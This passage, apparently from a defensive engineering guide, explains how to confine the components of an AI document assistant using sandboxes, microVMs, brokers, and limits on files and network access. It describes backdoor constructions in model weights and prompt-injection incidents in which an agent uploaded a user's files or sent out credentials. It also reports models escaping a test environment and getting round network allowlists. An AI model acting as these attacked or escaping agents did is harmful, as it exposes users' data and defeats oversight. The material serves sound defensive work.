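A safe format prevents the file from running code as it loads, but it does not limit what the model does afterwards. The weights could contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates. For example, a component that summarises contracts might leave out the penalty clause whenever a contract contains a certain phrase, but summarise other contracts accurately.

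Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a possible signature of the rest. It gives the attacker's chosen answer if the signature is valid and the honest classifier's answer otherwise.

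A tester who can only submit inputs would need to find one on which the two classifiers differ. That input would contain a valid signature, so finding it without the key would mean forging a signature, which no tester with realistic computing power can do if the signature scheme is secure. However, someone who can inspect the classifier may notice that it checks signatures.

Another construction withstands inspection of the weights, architecture and training data, but the proof covers only certain learning methods based on random features. These methods transform the input with randomly chosen numbers and train a simple model on the result. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with the random choices.

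Large language models do not learn this way, so the proof does not establish that a backdoor in component B's downloaded weights would be undetectable. It also does not show that anyone has planted one. The proof matters in practice because it shows that good test results cannot, in general, rule out a backdoor planted by a malicious supplier.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. If the correct answer is a linear function f of the input x, the user can choose a random r, ask the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtract the second answer from the first. Each input looks random by itself, so a trigger in x is unlikely to reach the model intact. This method works only if the correct answers have a simple mathematical structure, and document summaries have no known structure of that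 kind.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes cryptographic backdoors from poisoning backdoors, which an attacker plants by adding examples to the training data. The 2022 proofs give no reason to think that poisoning backdoors are also undetectable.

### Confining inference on a shared GPU

Component B's runtime already has to run outside the assistant's process, and the loader should run in the same confined process as the runtime. Giving that process access to a graphics processor (GPU) makes it harder to confine.

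To use the GPU, the runtime sends commands to the GPU driver, part of which runs in the kernel. A flaw in the driver could let the runtime take control of the kernel and then of the assistant. A system call filter offers limited protection because it must allow the calls that carry GPU commands and generally cannot examine the commands. Giving component B access to the GPU therefore adds a large, complicated driver to the trusted computing base.

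Other programs use the same GPU. The driver normally gives each process separate GPU memory, but data can remain after a computation ends. In January 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination that let one program read data another had left in a small, fast part of GPU memory. The firm's researchers used the flaw to reconstruct a language model's replies. On the assistant's computer, such a flaw could reveal the user's documents to another program, or another program's data to component B.

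Sharing a GPU also weakens availability, because the kernel's ordinary memory limit for a process does not usually cover graphics card memory, and a long GPU computation can freeze the display. Some data-centre GPUs can divide their memory and processing units between users in hardware, but desktop cards generally cannot.

Running the model on the main processor avoids these problems but is slower. A model with seven billion weights of two bytes each takes up 14 GB, just within component B's 16 GB limit. The processor reads nearly all the weights for each text fragment it generates. If memory delivers 50 GB per second, the model can generate at most 3.6 fragments per second, or about 430 in component B's two minutes. Reading the documents also takes some of that time. Storing each weight in four bits would reduce the model to 3.5 GB and raise the maximum to about 14 fragments per second,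 usually with some loss of quality.

### What KNOX protects

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) proposes a hardware-protected sandbox that would let regulators check how a company's agent behaves without seeing its weights. An Intel processor encrypts the memory of the virtual machine that runs the agent, and an NVIDIA H100 GPU extends the protection to GPU memory. The hardware also produces a signed record of the software it loaded, called an attestation, which an outsider can verify.

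A planning model lists the tool calls it expects the user's request to require. KNOX uses this list to set the permitted system calls, files and resource limits. A second model then carries out the request. A monitor blocks any tool call that differs from the plan in its tool, arguments or position, and the kernel restricts the system calls that tools make.

In tests with three models, the monitor blocked every unauthorised tool call and allowed every expected one. This result follows almost directly from requiring an exact match. The tools returned placeholder responses, so the tests do not measure how often a real task would need a step missing from the plan.

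In a more informative test of the two layers, the monitor alone stopped 74% of unauthorised actions in a set of 100 cases. It missed the rest because some system calls came from inside a tool, where it could not inspect them. With the kernel restrictions added, KNOX stopped all of them. The checks and attestations added less than 1% to the running time, excluding the overhead of protected hardware, which Duddu and colleagues estimate at below 7% from earlier benchmarks.

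KNOX's hardware protects the agent from its host computer, while the document assistant needs protection from its component. The hardware would be more useful if a vendor ran component B, because an attestation could let the assistant check which model and software would receive the user's documents. But Duddu and colleagues leave side channels open, and the hardware's signature does not directly prove that the system call restrictions were in force. KNOX also does not address faulty GPU drivers or several customers sharing one GPU.

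### Loading component B

If component B runs on the user's computer, the assistant's developers should take these steps in order:

1. Choose a model in safetensors format with an architecture that the runtime already supports. If it exists only as pickle, convert it once in a disposable virtual machine with no network connection or credentials, and treat the result as untrusted.
2. Record a cryptographic hash of every file, including the configuration and tokenizer, and check the hashes before each load. This detects later changes, but it does not show that the original files were safe.
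3. Refuse repository code and custom operators, and give users no setting that turns them on.
4. Start the confined process first and parse the files inside it. The assistant itself should read them only as bytes for hashing.
5. Run the model on the main processor if it can finish within two minutes. Otherwise, allow access to the GPU and add its driver and hardware to the guarantee's written assumptions.

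Component B's guarantee has to hold even if an attacker uses a file to take complete control of the runtime. The first three steps are still worthwhile because they make taking control harder. Loading a malicious pickle file without restrictions lets an attacker run code inside the sandbox immediately and start looking for flaws in the kernel or driver. With a data-only file, the attacker first has to find a usable fault in the parser or runtime.

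## Moving the component into its own process, container or virtual machine

A sandbox inside the assistant's process suits component A but not components B and C. The document assistant can instead run each component as a separate program and rely on the operating system or the processor to restrict what it can do.

### What a separate process provides

To run component A this way, the assistant starts a helper program that contains it, sends the helper the text of the documents through a pipe (a channel between two processes) and reads the summary from a second pipe. The helper has its own address space, so the assistant survives memory errors and crashes in component A. The assistant can also kill the helper at any time, so it can now enforce the 30-second limit. The mail credential is no longer in memory that component A's code can address, which makes a Spectre attack on the credential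 much harder. Copying text through a pipe is slower than passing a memory address, but the user would rarely notice the delay.

However, the helper still runs with the user's permissions. Component A could open the file that holds the mail credential, delete the user's tax records or connect to any server. It might also read the assistant's memory, because operating systems have a debugging interface that lets one process examine another belonging to the same user. Many Linux distributions restrict this interface, but the assistant's developers cannot assume that every user runs one of them. A new process may also inherit files that its parent left open.

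### The Visual Studio Code extension host

Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, runs its extensions (plugins) in a separate process called the extension host. According to VS Code's *Extension Host*, this prevents extensions from delaying the editor's start-up and from slowing or modifying its interface. The editor also loads an extension only when the user does something that requires it, such as opening a Markdown file.

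These measures protect the editor's stability but do little to protect the user's files. VS Code's *Extension runtime security* explains that the extension host has the same permissions as the editor, so an extension can read and write files, make network requests and run other programs. Extensions in the same extension host also share a process.

VS Code relies on vetting to keep harmful extensions out. Its marketplace scans every new extension and update for malware, runs extensions in a virtual machine to observe their behaviour, and can uninstall malicious extensions from users' computers. The editor also asks users whether they trust a new publisher. None of these measures limits what an extension can access once it runs. *Developers Are Victims Too* (2024) ran selected extensions in an instrumented copy of the editor and scanned for malicious content and known vulnerabilities. It found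 suspicious behaviour in 5.6% of the extensions it collected, including behaviour that could leak code or personal information. Some of these extensions may be carelessly written rather than malicious, and the study predates the prompt about new publishers.

VS Code has since moved its agents into another process. Lourens, Peet and Murtaugh (2026) explain in *Introducing the Agent Host for persistent, portable agent sessions* that agent loops used to run in each window's extension host, so closing the window stopped the agent. In the new Agent Host, an agent keeps working after the user closes the folder, and several windows can connect to the same session. They justify the change by how long sessions last and how clients share them, and describe no new limit on what the agent can reach. A developer who sees that a host runs its agent in a "dedicated process" therefore still needs to check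 what rights that process has.

### Landlock and seccomp

Linux offers programs roughly 340 system calls, which lead into tens of millions of lines of kernel code, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), an engineer's overview of these techniques. A flaw in any of that code the component can reach might let it take over the computer. Two kernel features, Landlock and seccomp, reduce what a process can reach, but the process still uses the host's kernel.

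Landlock lets a process give up some of its own access without needing administrator rights. According to the feature's official documentation, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the process lists the folders and network ports it may use, then asks the kernel to enforce the list. It can add restrictions later but can never remove any. Every process it starts afterwards inherits the restrictions, and Component C's guarantee depends on this inheritance.

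For component A, the helper would set the following rules before running any of the component's code:

- It may read the selected folder and component A's installation directory. That directory has to include every library component A uses, because the guarantee allows no other files.
- It may read and write the scratch directory.
- It may not use TCP or UDP, the two protocols that carry most internet traffic.
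- It may not send signals to processes outside the sandbox or connect to their local sockets.

Landlock checks a file when a process opens it, so the helper can still use a file that the assistant opened earlier and passed to it. The assistant should close everything the helper does not need. Landlock's network rules restrict port numbers, not addresses, so allowing port 443 would permit connections to almost any website.

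Landlock's protection depends on the kernel version. Linux 5.13 introduced it with rules only for files, and later versions added rules for TCP and then UDP. Salaün recommends that programs skip any rule the kernel does not support, so that users get as much protection as possible. That is sensible when Landlock is just an extra safeguard, but on an older kernel it would make the assistant's promise of no network access false. The assistant should check the version and refuse to run the component if a necessary rule is missing and nothing else enforces the same limit.

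Seccomp can supply some of those missing limits. It runs a small filter on every system call and blocks any call the filter does not allow. A filter can stop a process from creating network sockets, provided it also blocks io_uring, an interface that performs many operations without a separate system call for each. But the filter receives only the call's number and its numeric arguments. When a program opens a file, the filter receives the memory location of the file's name and cannot read the name. Sandboxes therefore normally use Landlock to restrict which files a process can access and seccomp to restrict which kinds of system call it can make.

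The component can still attack the kernel through every system call that the filter allows. Docker's default filter blocks 40 to 50 calls and leaves around 300. Component A needs far fewer, because it only reads text, computes and returns text. A narrow filter reduces the amount of kernel code the component can reach, but all the kernel code behind the remaining calls stays in the trusted computing base, along with the code that sets up the rules.

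### Namespaces and containers

A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one kind of system resource. Linux has eight types, covering resources such as mounted folders, the list of processes and the network. If component C's mount namespace contains only the selected folder, a scratch directory and the software C needs, C has no path to the user's tax records. If its network namespace has no outside connection, its programs cannot reach the internet.

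A container combines several namespaces with a seccomp filter and an image, which is a package of files for the programs inside. It also uses control groups, a kernel feature that limits memory, processor time and the number of processes. Tools such as bubblewrap and firejail use namespaces without an image, so they start faster.

All of these share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let code bypass every namespace at once. Namespaces can also expose more of the kernel. Salaün points out that Linux lets a process create a user namespace without special rights and gives it full administrator privileges inside. Those privileges do not apply directly outside the namespace, but they let the process use kernel code it could not otherwise reach. A sandbox should therefore prevent the code inside it from creating new namespaces, which the latest version of Landlock can do.

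The program that sets up a container also has to work correctly. In January 2024, runc, the standard program for starting containers, had a flaw (CVE-2024-21626) that left a host file reference open and gave containers access to the host's files, even though the mount namespace itself was intact. Three more runc flaws in 2025 allowed code inside a container to write to protected paths on the host.

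A developer can also turn off most of a container's protection. Docker's privileged mode removes the seccomp filter and the restrictions on administrator privileges and devices. shayon.dev reports that developers sometimes enable this mode to build another sandbox inside the container, and argues that the result is weaker than an ordinary container. Docker's *Extension security* explains that part of a Docker Desktop extension can run in a container, but the extension still has the user's permissions. It can run any Docker command, including one that starts a new container with the user's folders mounted, so a container does not confine a component that can control the software that creates containers.

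### gVisor's user-space kernel

gVisor places a second kernel between the component and the host's kernel. This second kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program written in Go, a memory-safe language. It intercepts the guest's system calls and performs them itself, using its own versions of about 200 Linux calls.

When one of component C's programs opens a spreadsheet, the Sentry receives the request and passes it to the Gofer, a separate process that handles files on its behalf. The program's call never reaches the host's kernel. The Sentry needs the host for some work, but it uses only about 70 host calls.

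The guest can attack the Sentry directly, and researchers have found vulnerabilities in it. An attacker who takes over the Sentry then needs a second flaw, either in the Gofer or in the host code behind those 70 calls. The trusted computing base still includes the host's kernel, but the guest can reach much less of it.

Intercepting each call slows programs, particularly those that read and write many files, and some build tools depend on Linux details that the Sentry does not reproduce. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service. That code runs on Anthropic's servers and its files last for one session, so the sandbox mainly protects Anthropic's systems and protects its customers from one another.

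### MicroVMs

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor keeps its memory separate from the host's. A microVM is a small virtual machine built to start quickly. Firecracker, for example, omits most of the devices that an ordinary virtual machine emulates. If one of component C's programs took over the microVM's kernel, it would control the microVM but still could not access the assistant's memory or files.

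The guest can still attack the hypervisor, the part of the host's kernel that manages the processor's virtualisation features. It can also attack the virtual machine monitor, an ordinary host process that imitates a disk, a network card and a few other devices. An escape requires a flaw in one of these or in the processor. All three belong to the trusted computing base, but the hypervisor and the monitor are far smaller than a complete kernel. If the host shares a folder with the guest, the guest can also attack the code that handles the sharing.

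A microVM needs memory for its own kernel and a processor with virtualisation features. Firecracker does not give guests access to a graphics processor, but alternatives such as Cloud Hypervisor can provide it. A virtual machine also hides its contents from the host's security software. Anthropic's corporate customers asked why their tools could not monitor activity inside Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, which runs code in a virtual machine. Anthropic lets them export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

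### How Sandlock divides the work

Some agents run dozens of short commands a minute on a developer's own computer. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, May 2026) presents a sandbox designed for such agents. It uses Landlock and seccomp, and needs no administrator rights, container or image.

Sandlock sorts its rules by when the information needed to apply them is available. Some limits are fixed before a program starts, such as which folders it may read and which system calls it may never make. Sandlock gives these to the kernel, which enforces them on its own. Other decisions depend on values that exist only while the program runs, such as the address it tries to contact. For those, seccomp pauses the system call and notifies Sandlock's supervisor, a process outside the sandbox that decides how to handle the call. The supervisor acts as a broker, a trusted program that checks a confined component's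 requests before performing them. The program cannot start until the supervisor is ready.

The supervisor has to ensure that a value does not change between being checked and being used. Suppose the assistant permits component C to contact only the vendor that runs its model. One of component C's programs requests a connection and gives the kernel the memory location of the vendor's address. If the supervisor reads the address, approves it and lets the call continue, the kernel will then read the address again, and by then another thread in the program could have replaced it.

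Sandlock deals with this problem in three ways, depending on the request:

- For a network connection, the supervisor copies the address into its own memory and checks the copy. It then obtains a duplicate of the program's socket and makes the connection itself, using the copy. The original call never continues, so later changes to the program's memory have no effect.
- When a program starts another program, the host may want to inspect the command's arguments. The supervisor first freezes every thread and process that could change them. If it cannot freeze them all, Sandlock refuses the request.
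- For file permissions, Sandlock relies on Landlock's fixed rules. The kernel both checks and opens the file, so the supervisor never has to approve a path that could change afterwards.

The host can use the arguments to decide when to tighten its limits, for example by cutting off network access once an installation step ends and the installed program starts. Wang and Zheng warn against treating the arguments as a boundary, because a program can rename a forbidden tool or write its own version.

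Salaün's documentation advises caution about this type of design, because a supervisor outside the kernel can lose a race with the program or track the kernel's state incorrectly. Sandlock reduces the risk by having the kernel enforce fixed rules. But the supervisor makes network connections with its own rights, so a mistake in its address check could let a program reach a forbidden server.

Sandlock can also capture a program's changes to files. The program reads the changed version while the originals stay as they were, and the host later keeps or discards the changes. This suits component C, whose programs may alter copies of the documents but not the originals. But by default the supervisor handles these file operations too, so the guarantee depends on more of the supervisor's code.

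Sandlock's memory limit is weaker than the one control groups provide. The supervisor counts the address space a program requests, but misses some kinds of growth. Wang and Zheng consider this adequate for accidental overuse by buggy programs, but recommend control groups against programs that deliberately try to exhaust the kernel's memory. Component C's guarantee covers every program, so the assistant would need control groups.

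Sandlock behaved as its policy required in ten tests of allowed and forbidden actions, such as reading a private folder or starting too many processes. These tests confirm that the rules take effect, but they do not measure how well the sandbox resists a skilled attacker. Wang and Zheng do not claim that Sandlock protects against kernel flaws, side channels, attackers with administrator rights or deliberate exhaustion of shared kernel resources. They recommend a microVM when hostile programs from different customers share a computer.

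The version in the paper will not run on kernels older than Linux 6.12, because they lack some Landlock rules it needs. pkg.go.dev's *sandlock Go SDK* (2026) describes an August release that keeps this requirement by default but lets developers weaken or disable the missing protections to support older kernels. An assistant that used those settings would need a separate, weaker guarantee for the affected computers.

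### Startup costs

An agent that starts a new sandbox for every command adds the sandbox's startup time to each one. The table is based on the approximate times in Wang and Zheng's comparison and an assumed rate of 40 commands a minute for component C. Rootless Docker is Docker run without administrator rights.

| Sandbox | Time per start | Total per minute | Total for a ten-minute call |
|---|---|---|---|
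| Sandlock | 6 ms | 0.24 s | 2.4 s |
| bubblewrap or firejail | 30 ms | 1.2 s | 12 s |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | 4 s | 40 s |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 8 s | 80 s |
| Rootless Docker | 300 ms | 12 s | 120 s |

Component C would spend two of its ten minutes waiting for sandboxes to start if it used rootless Docker, but the wait would be negligible with Sandlock.

These figures come from Sandlock's developers, who measured only two systems, Sandlock and Docker with administrator rights. They timed a trivial command 20 times on one computer and took the median. Docker took roughly 260 ms, about 44 times as long as Sandlock. The paper gives no method for the other times, including the one for rootless Docker. The project's PyPI page, *Sandlock*, gives different estimates of about 1 ms for Sandlock, 100 ms for both Firecracker and gVisor, and 200 ms for a container. On those figures, gVisor would add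 4 seconds a minute, the same as Firecracker. Sandlock is probably much faster than containers, but the figures are too rough to rank gVisor against Firecracker.

Reusing a sandbox changes the total startup time much more than these uncertainties do. If the assistant uses one sandbox for the whole call, it has to start it only once. Rootless Docker would then add 0.3 seconds in ten minutes instead of 120, and Firecracker 0.1 seconds instead of 40. Each command would still take a little time to start as an ordinary process. An assistant that reuses its sandbox therefore has little reason to choose a weaker layer to save startup time.

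The disadvantage is that commands in the same sandbox can affect one another. A program that follows hidden instructions in one invoice might leave a background process running that changes the totals for the next invoice. Component C's guarantee applies to all the programs in a call as a group, so sharing a sandbox within one call does not weaken it. Reusing the sandbox for another folder would weaken it, because a program could keep the first folder's contents. Lampson's first requirement, that a confined program have no memory between calls, rules out such reuse.

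A host can also prepare a clean sandbox once and copy it. It starts a microVM, installs the necessary software, saves a snapshot of the machine's state and later restores copies in milliseconds. If the host takes the snapshot before any documents enter, every call starts without data from earlier calls. Sandlock similarly initialises a program once and then creates confined copies of the process, which share the original's memory until they change it. In Wang and Zheng's test, 1,000 copies took about 530 ms, so 40 would take about 21 ms.

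### Which parts of an agent go inside

Developers have to decide whether to sandbox the whole agent, including its loop and the tools it can call, or only the programs that the model writes.

The first version of Claude Cowork ran the agent loop inside its virtual machine, along with local tool servers, which are programs on the user's computer that give an agent extra functions. Credentials stayed outside, and the machine could access only the folders Cowork shared with it. No process outside the machine could exempt the agent from these limits. In Claude Code, however, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, so a persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval could lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

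Anthropic later moved the loop out of the virtual machine because Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. The agent can now still reply to the user and help fix the problem. The programs it runs stay inside the machine, which still limits their access to files and the network. Anthropic judged the effect on security to be minimal.

That assessment is convincing for the programs but less so for the loop. A flaw in how the loop handles the model's output used to affect a process inside the virtual machine. It now affects one on the host, so the loop has become part of the trusted computing base.

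Anthropic moved the local tool servers out of the virtual machine as well. They were harder to audit inside it, updates to it could break the software they depended on, and some needed to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases. Cowork now treats them like any other software the user installs, and a company's administrators can decide which ones to allow. The virtual machine no longer protects the user from a malicious local tool server. It also cannot stop the agent from using a benign one to do harm, such as deleting records from a database that programs inside the virtual machine cannot reach.

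Code editors and programming agents often confine an even smaller part of the agent:

- Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox in Claude Code for shell commands and the processes they start. Local tool servers and certain plugin processes keep the user's full access, and a rule that blocks sandboxed commands from reading a file does not stop Claude Code's built-in file reader. Anthropic advises users who want a single boundary around everything to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.
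- VS Code's sandbox for agents also covers shell commands, and users can extend it to some tool servers. According to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, the built-in tools for reading and editing files remain outside and rely on permission checks. The same documentation cautions that the sandbox is not a standalone security boundary and does not block network access by default. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* still labels the feature a preview, or experimental on Windows.
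- Zed, another code editor, applies its sandbox to the agent's terminal and web-fetching tools, but not to extensions or the editor itself.

If a prompt injection leads the agent to write a program that reads the mail credential, the sandbox can block it. If the agent uses a built-in file reader instead, the host's process opens the file with the user's rights, and only the host's permission check can prevent that. So the assistant's developers need to examine every tool the loop can call from outside the sandbox, as well as the sandbox itself.

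### Choosing a layer for each component

Component A should be compiled to WebAssembly and run in a helper process confined by Landlock and a narrow seccomp filter. If an attacker escaped from WebAssembly, the helper would still have no network access and could open only the permitted files. Control groups can enforce the memory limit. Starting the helper adds a few milliseconds to each summary.

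**Component B** is a closer choice. In a panel discussion reported in April 2026 by Superuser, the OpenInfra Foundation's publication, Janet Kuo of Google suggested that agents which only summarise text may be safe in ordinary containers. Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA replied that prompt injection could lead even a summariser to misbehave, and recommended stronger isolation for any program its operator does not fully trust. Kaiser helps run Kata Containers, a project that puts containers inside small virtual machines, so he has some interest in the answer. The better reason to use a virtual machine for component B is that a malicious weights file might take control of the runtime and attack the kernel. Prompt injection is a poor reason, because the model can only return text and a stronger sandbox would not make that text more trustworthy.

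A process with Landlock and a narrow seccomp filter is a reasonable choice for component B, because the runtime needs few kinds of system call. If users can install weights from any publisher, a microVM is safer when the model runs on the main processor, and it starts quickly compared with the time needed to load 14 GB of weights. A microVM is less practical when the model runs on a graphics processor, because a desktop computer often has only one and needs it for the display. The process sandbox is then the remaining option, and the graphics driver stays in the trusted computing base.

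The assistant can load the weights into a confined process that never receives documents, then copy that process for each summary and end the copy afterwards. This avoids reloading the weights and keeps one summary's documents from reaching the next. The assistant has to copy the process before the runtime starts additional threads, because copying a process with several threads can leave shared data locked or corrupt.

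**Component C** should run its programs in a new microVM for each call, because they need such a wide range of system calls that a seccomp filter would leave much of the host's kernel exposed. shayon.dev argues that on a developer's computer, a careless agent that reads or changes the wrong files is a likelier problem than a kernel attack, and this is probably true of everyday use. But in 2026 OpenAI's models left a test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, which shows that models can find such flaws. Those models were taking a cybersecurity test, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a summariser would try to escape, but component C's guarantee has to hold however rare the attempts are.

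The agent loop should run outside the microVM in its own process, restricted by Landlock and seccomp and without access to the user's files or the credential. The loop can then still respond if the microVM fails, which is the advantage Anthropic found in moving it. The loop also stays confined, as the guarantee for every agent loop requires. If the assistant's developers write and review the loop themselves, they could run it inside the assistant, but the guarantee would then cover only that loop.

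If the microVM cannot start, the loop should report the failure to the user and summarise only the text it can obtain without running programs. It should never fall back to running programs directly on the host.

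## Granting files, network access and credentials

A microVM with no documents, network connection or credentials would confine component C very well, but C would have nothing to summarise. The document assistant's developers therefore have to decide what to let through the boundary, and the sandbox will enforce their policy even if it is careless.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

To open a file, an ordinary program gives the kernel only the file's name, and the kernel applies the rights of the user who started the program. Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this ambient authority in *Capability Myths Demolished*, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to doors that have no keys and open automatically for anyone allowed through.

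*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about the danger of this arrangement. Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, had a compiler that recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let the compiler write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

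The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own special permission, and could not specify which one to use for a given file. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. Checking for forbidden names would not have solved the problem, because someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared, and some users had good reasons to write to that directory. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

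Hardy's solution uses capabilities for files, much as CHERI uses them for memory. Each capability names a file and permits its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not supply one, so the compiler would not need to check file names.

With access lists, which record who may use each file, a program names a file separately from the right to use it. That separation caused the compiler's mistake. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access lists and capabilities are fundamentally different.

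A Unix file descriptor, a number that refers to a file the process already has open, is close to a capability. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes a fix for the compiler in which a separate launcher with limited rights opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. The assistant can do the same for component A by passing descriptors for open documents to the helper process, which then needs no permission to open them itself.

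Component C is also a deputy, since it acts for the user but can follow instructions from whoever wrote a document. Capabilities limit which resources it can misuse when it follows those instructions, but it can still misuse the capabilities it holds. If component C had one capability to read the folder and another to send mail, a prompt injection could lead it to mail the documents to a stranger.

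### How a broker uses a credential for a component

A broker lets a component benefit from a credential without holding it. Suppose a vendor runs component C's model and requires an access token for the assistant's account. The request can then work as follows:

1. The assistant starts the agent loop with one open channel to the broker and no other connection.
2. The loop sends the text for the model through this channel, without a token or a destination.
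3. The broker identifies the loop by its channel and looks up what the assistant has granted it.
4. The broker checks the request against the grant, including its length and the time remaining.
5. The broker writes a new request to the vendor, adds the token and sends it.
6. The broker returns the model's text to the loop and records the exchange in a log that component C cannot change.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a broker of this kind for Claude Code on the web, which runs the programming agent on remote servers. To upload code to GitHub, the agent presents a limited credential made for the broker. The broker checks this credential and confirms that the agent is changing only the permitted branch. It then attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

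A broker is also a deputy, because it uses its own token to carry out the component's instructions. If it accepted requests such as "send this to any address, with the token", it would have the same flaw as the compiler. The assistant's broker should offer only a narrow operation, such as "generate text from this input", so that component C chooses only the input.

A more general design is a proxy that adds credentials to ordinary web requests. Programs can then use many services without special tools. However, the proxy must decrypt their traffic to insert the credential, and the programs must trust a certificate it supplies. Anthropic points out that a custom tool avoids this decryption. The assistant needs only one outside service for component C, so a custom operation is simpler.

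Brokers also make access easy to withdraw. Miller and colleagues describe a forwarder that passes messages to a resource until its owner tells it to stop. Everyone with a copy of the reference to the forwarder then loses access at once. The assistant can likewise close the broker's end of the channel when a call finishes, without finding every process that might still hold the other end.

### Files

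Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands starts from broad read access. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can by default read nearly the whole computer, including credential files, unless the user blocks them. This suits programming tools, which need libraries and settings from many places, but the user has to remember where every secret is. The assistant can start with nothing and add the selected folder:

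1. **Resolve links before checking paths.** A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another path. Suppose the Invoices folder contains a link called "old" that leads to the directory holding the mail credential. The path "Invoices/old/token" appears to be inside Invoices, but opening it would open the credential. The assistant must find the link's real destination and reject it if it lies outside the folder. It should then read from the file it has already opened, because another program could change the link after the check.
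2. **Leave out known credential files.** Even a read-only folder can contain access keys, so Anthropic recommends excluding them or copying only the files a task needs. The assistant can recognise some credential files by name, but it will miss a password that the user typed into an ordinary document.
3. **Copy the remaining documents to a read-only disk image.** The assistant attaches this image to the microVM. Copying a large folder takes time, but the microVM then has no route to the originals and no live file-sharing code to attack.
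4. **Attach a separate scratch disk.** Component C's programs can change copies of the documents there. The disk's size enforces the 1 GB limit, and the assistant erases it after the call.

An agent that edits the user's own files needs broader access. Anthropic's Claude Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The no-deletion mode guards against files being carelessly deleted during a clean-up, but a program can still destroy a document by overwriting it.

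### Network access

The safest starting point is no network access. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, runs commands on the user's computer without network access by default, and Claude Code starts with an empty list of allowed domains. Any exception should specify a destination, a method and an account.

Filtering by destination is less precise than it looks. By default, Claude Code's network proxy checks the hostname a program requests but doesn't decrypt the traffic, so code may be able to disguise its real destination, as Anthropic acknowledges. A domain such as github.com also serves many accounts, possibly including an attacker's. Hostname lookups can also carry data out of the sandbox, so the NVIDIA AI red team's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends allowing them only through trusted servers.

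A host can also restrict a web request's method, which specifies the kind of operation requested. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option in the cloud version of Codex to allow only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally retrieve information without changing anything on the server. This does little for confidentiality, because a program could include a 40-character mail token in the address it requests.

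Anthropic learned from the Claude Cowork case that it matters which account receives data, even when the domain is approved. Hidden instructions in a malicious file led Claude to upload a user's files to the attacker's account, using an access key that the file also contained. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination domain.

| What the filter checks | Would it have stopped the upload? |
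|---|---|
| Destination | No; the files went to an approved domain |
| Destination and method | No, if ordinary model requests use the same method |
| Destination and function | Yes, if the product has no need to upload files |
| Destination and account | Yes; the key belonged to someone else's account |

Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry for a domain is a capability grant, because it permits every function the agent can reach there. It added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the token issued to the session's virtual machine. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's service fetch material from elsewhere.

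Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. For the assistant, a broker outside the microVM is a better choice because it can identify the sender by the channel and keeps working even if a program takes over the microVM's kernel. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, similarly handles model requests with a router outside the sandbox. The router removes any credentials the sandbox supplied and inserts the configured ones, so an attacker's key would never reach the service.

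Checking the account does not restrict the service's other functions. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, reports that in tests where the sandbox allowed connections only to the model service, some models still reached other websites through the service's own web search and page retrieval. The assistant's broker should turn off these functions and any file storage the vendor offers.

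### Credentials

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The employee received the malicious prompt in an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send out its contents.

Because the exercise repeated a single prompt, it does not measure how often such attacks succeed in general. But the user had entered the instruction, so Claude's own defences had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic believes a human contractor would have followed it too.

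Limits on files and egress would have worked, because they apply regardless of who gives the instruction. A file limit would have stopped the agent from reading the credentials, and an egress limit would have blocked the transfer. An agent needs both, because with only a file limit it could still send out any secret in the folders it may read, and with only an egress limit it could alter programs or settings elsewhere on the computer to gain network access.

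The document assistant can avoid this risk for its own credentials by keeping them outside the boundary. Claude Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain, a protected store for passwords and tokens. The virtual machine receives a narrower token for each session, and revoking that token does not affect the user's credentials.

Some programs won't run without a credential, so a host may have to give them a placeholder. In Docker's agent sandboxes, the program receives a meaningless value, and a proxy on the host puts the real credential into the program's outgoing requests. Claude Code has a similar option, which can also replace just the secret part of a file. By default, though, sandboxed commands can read the real file if the pattern meant to find the secret matches nothing.

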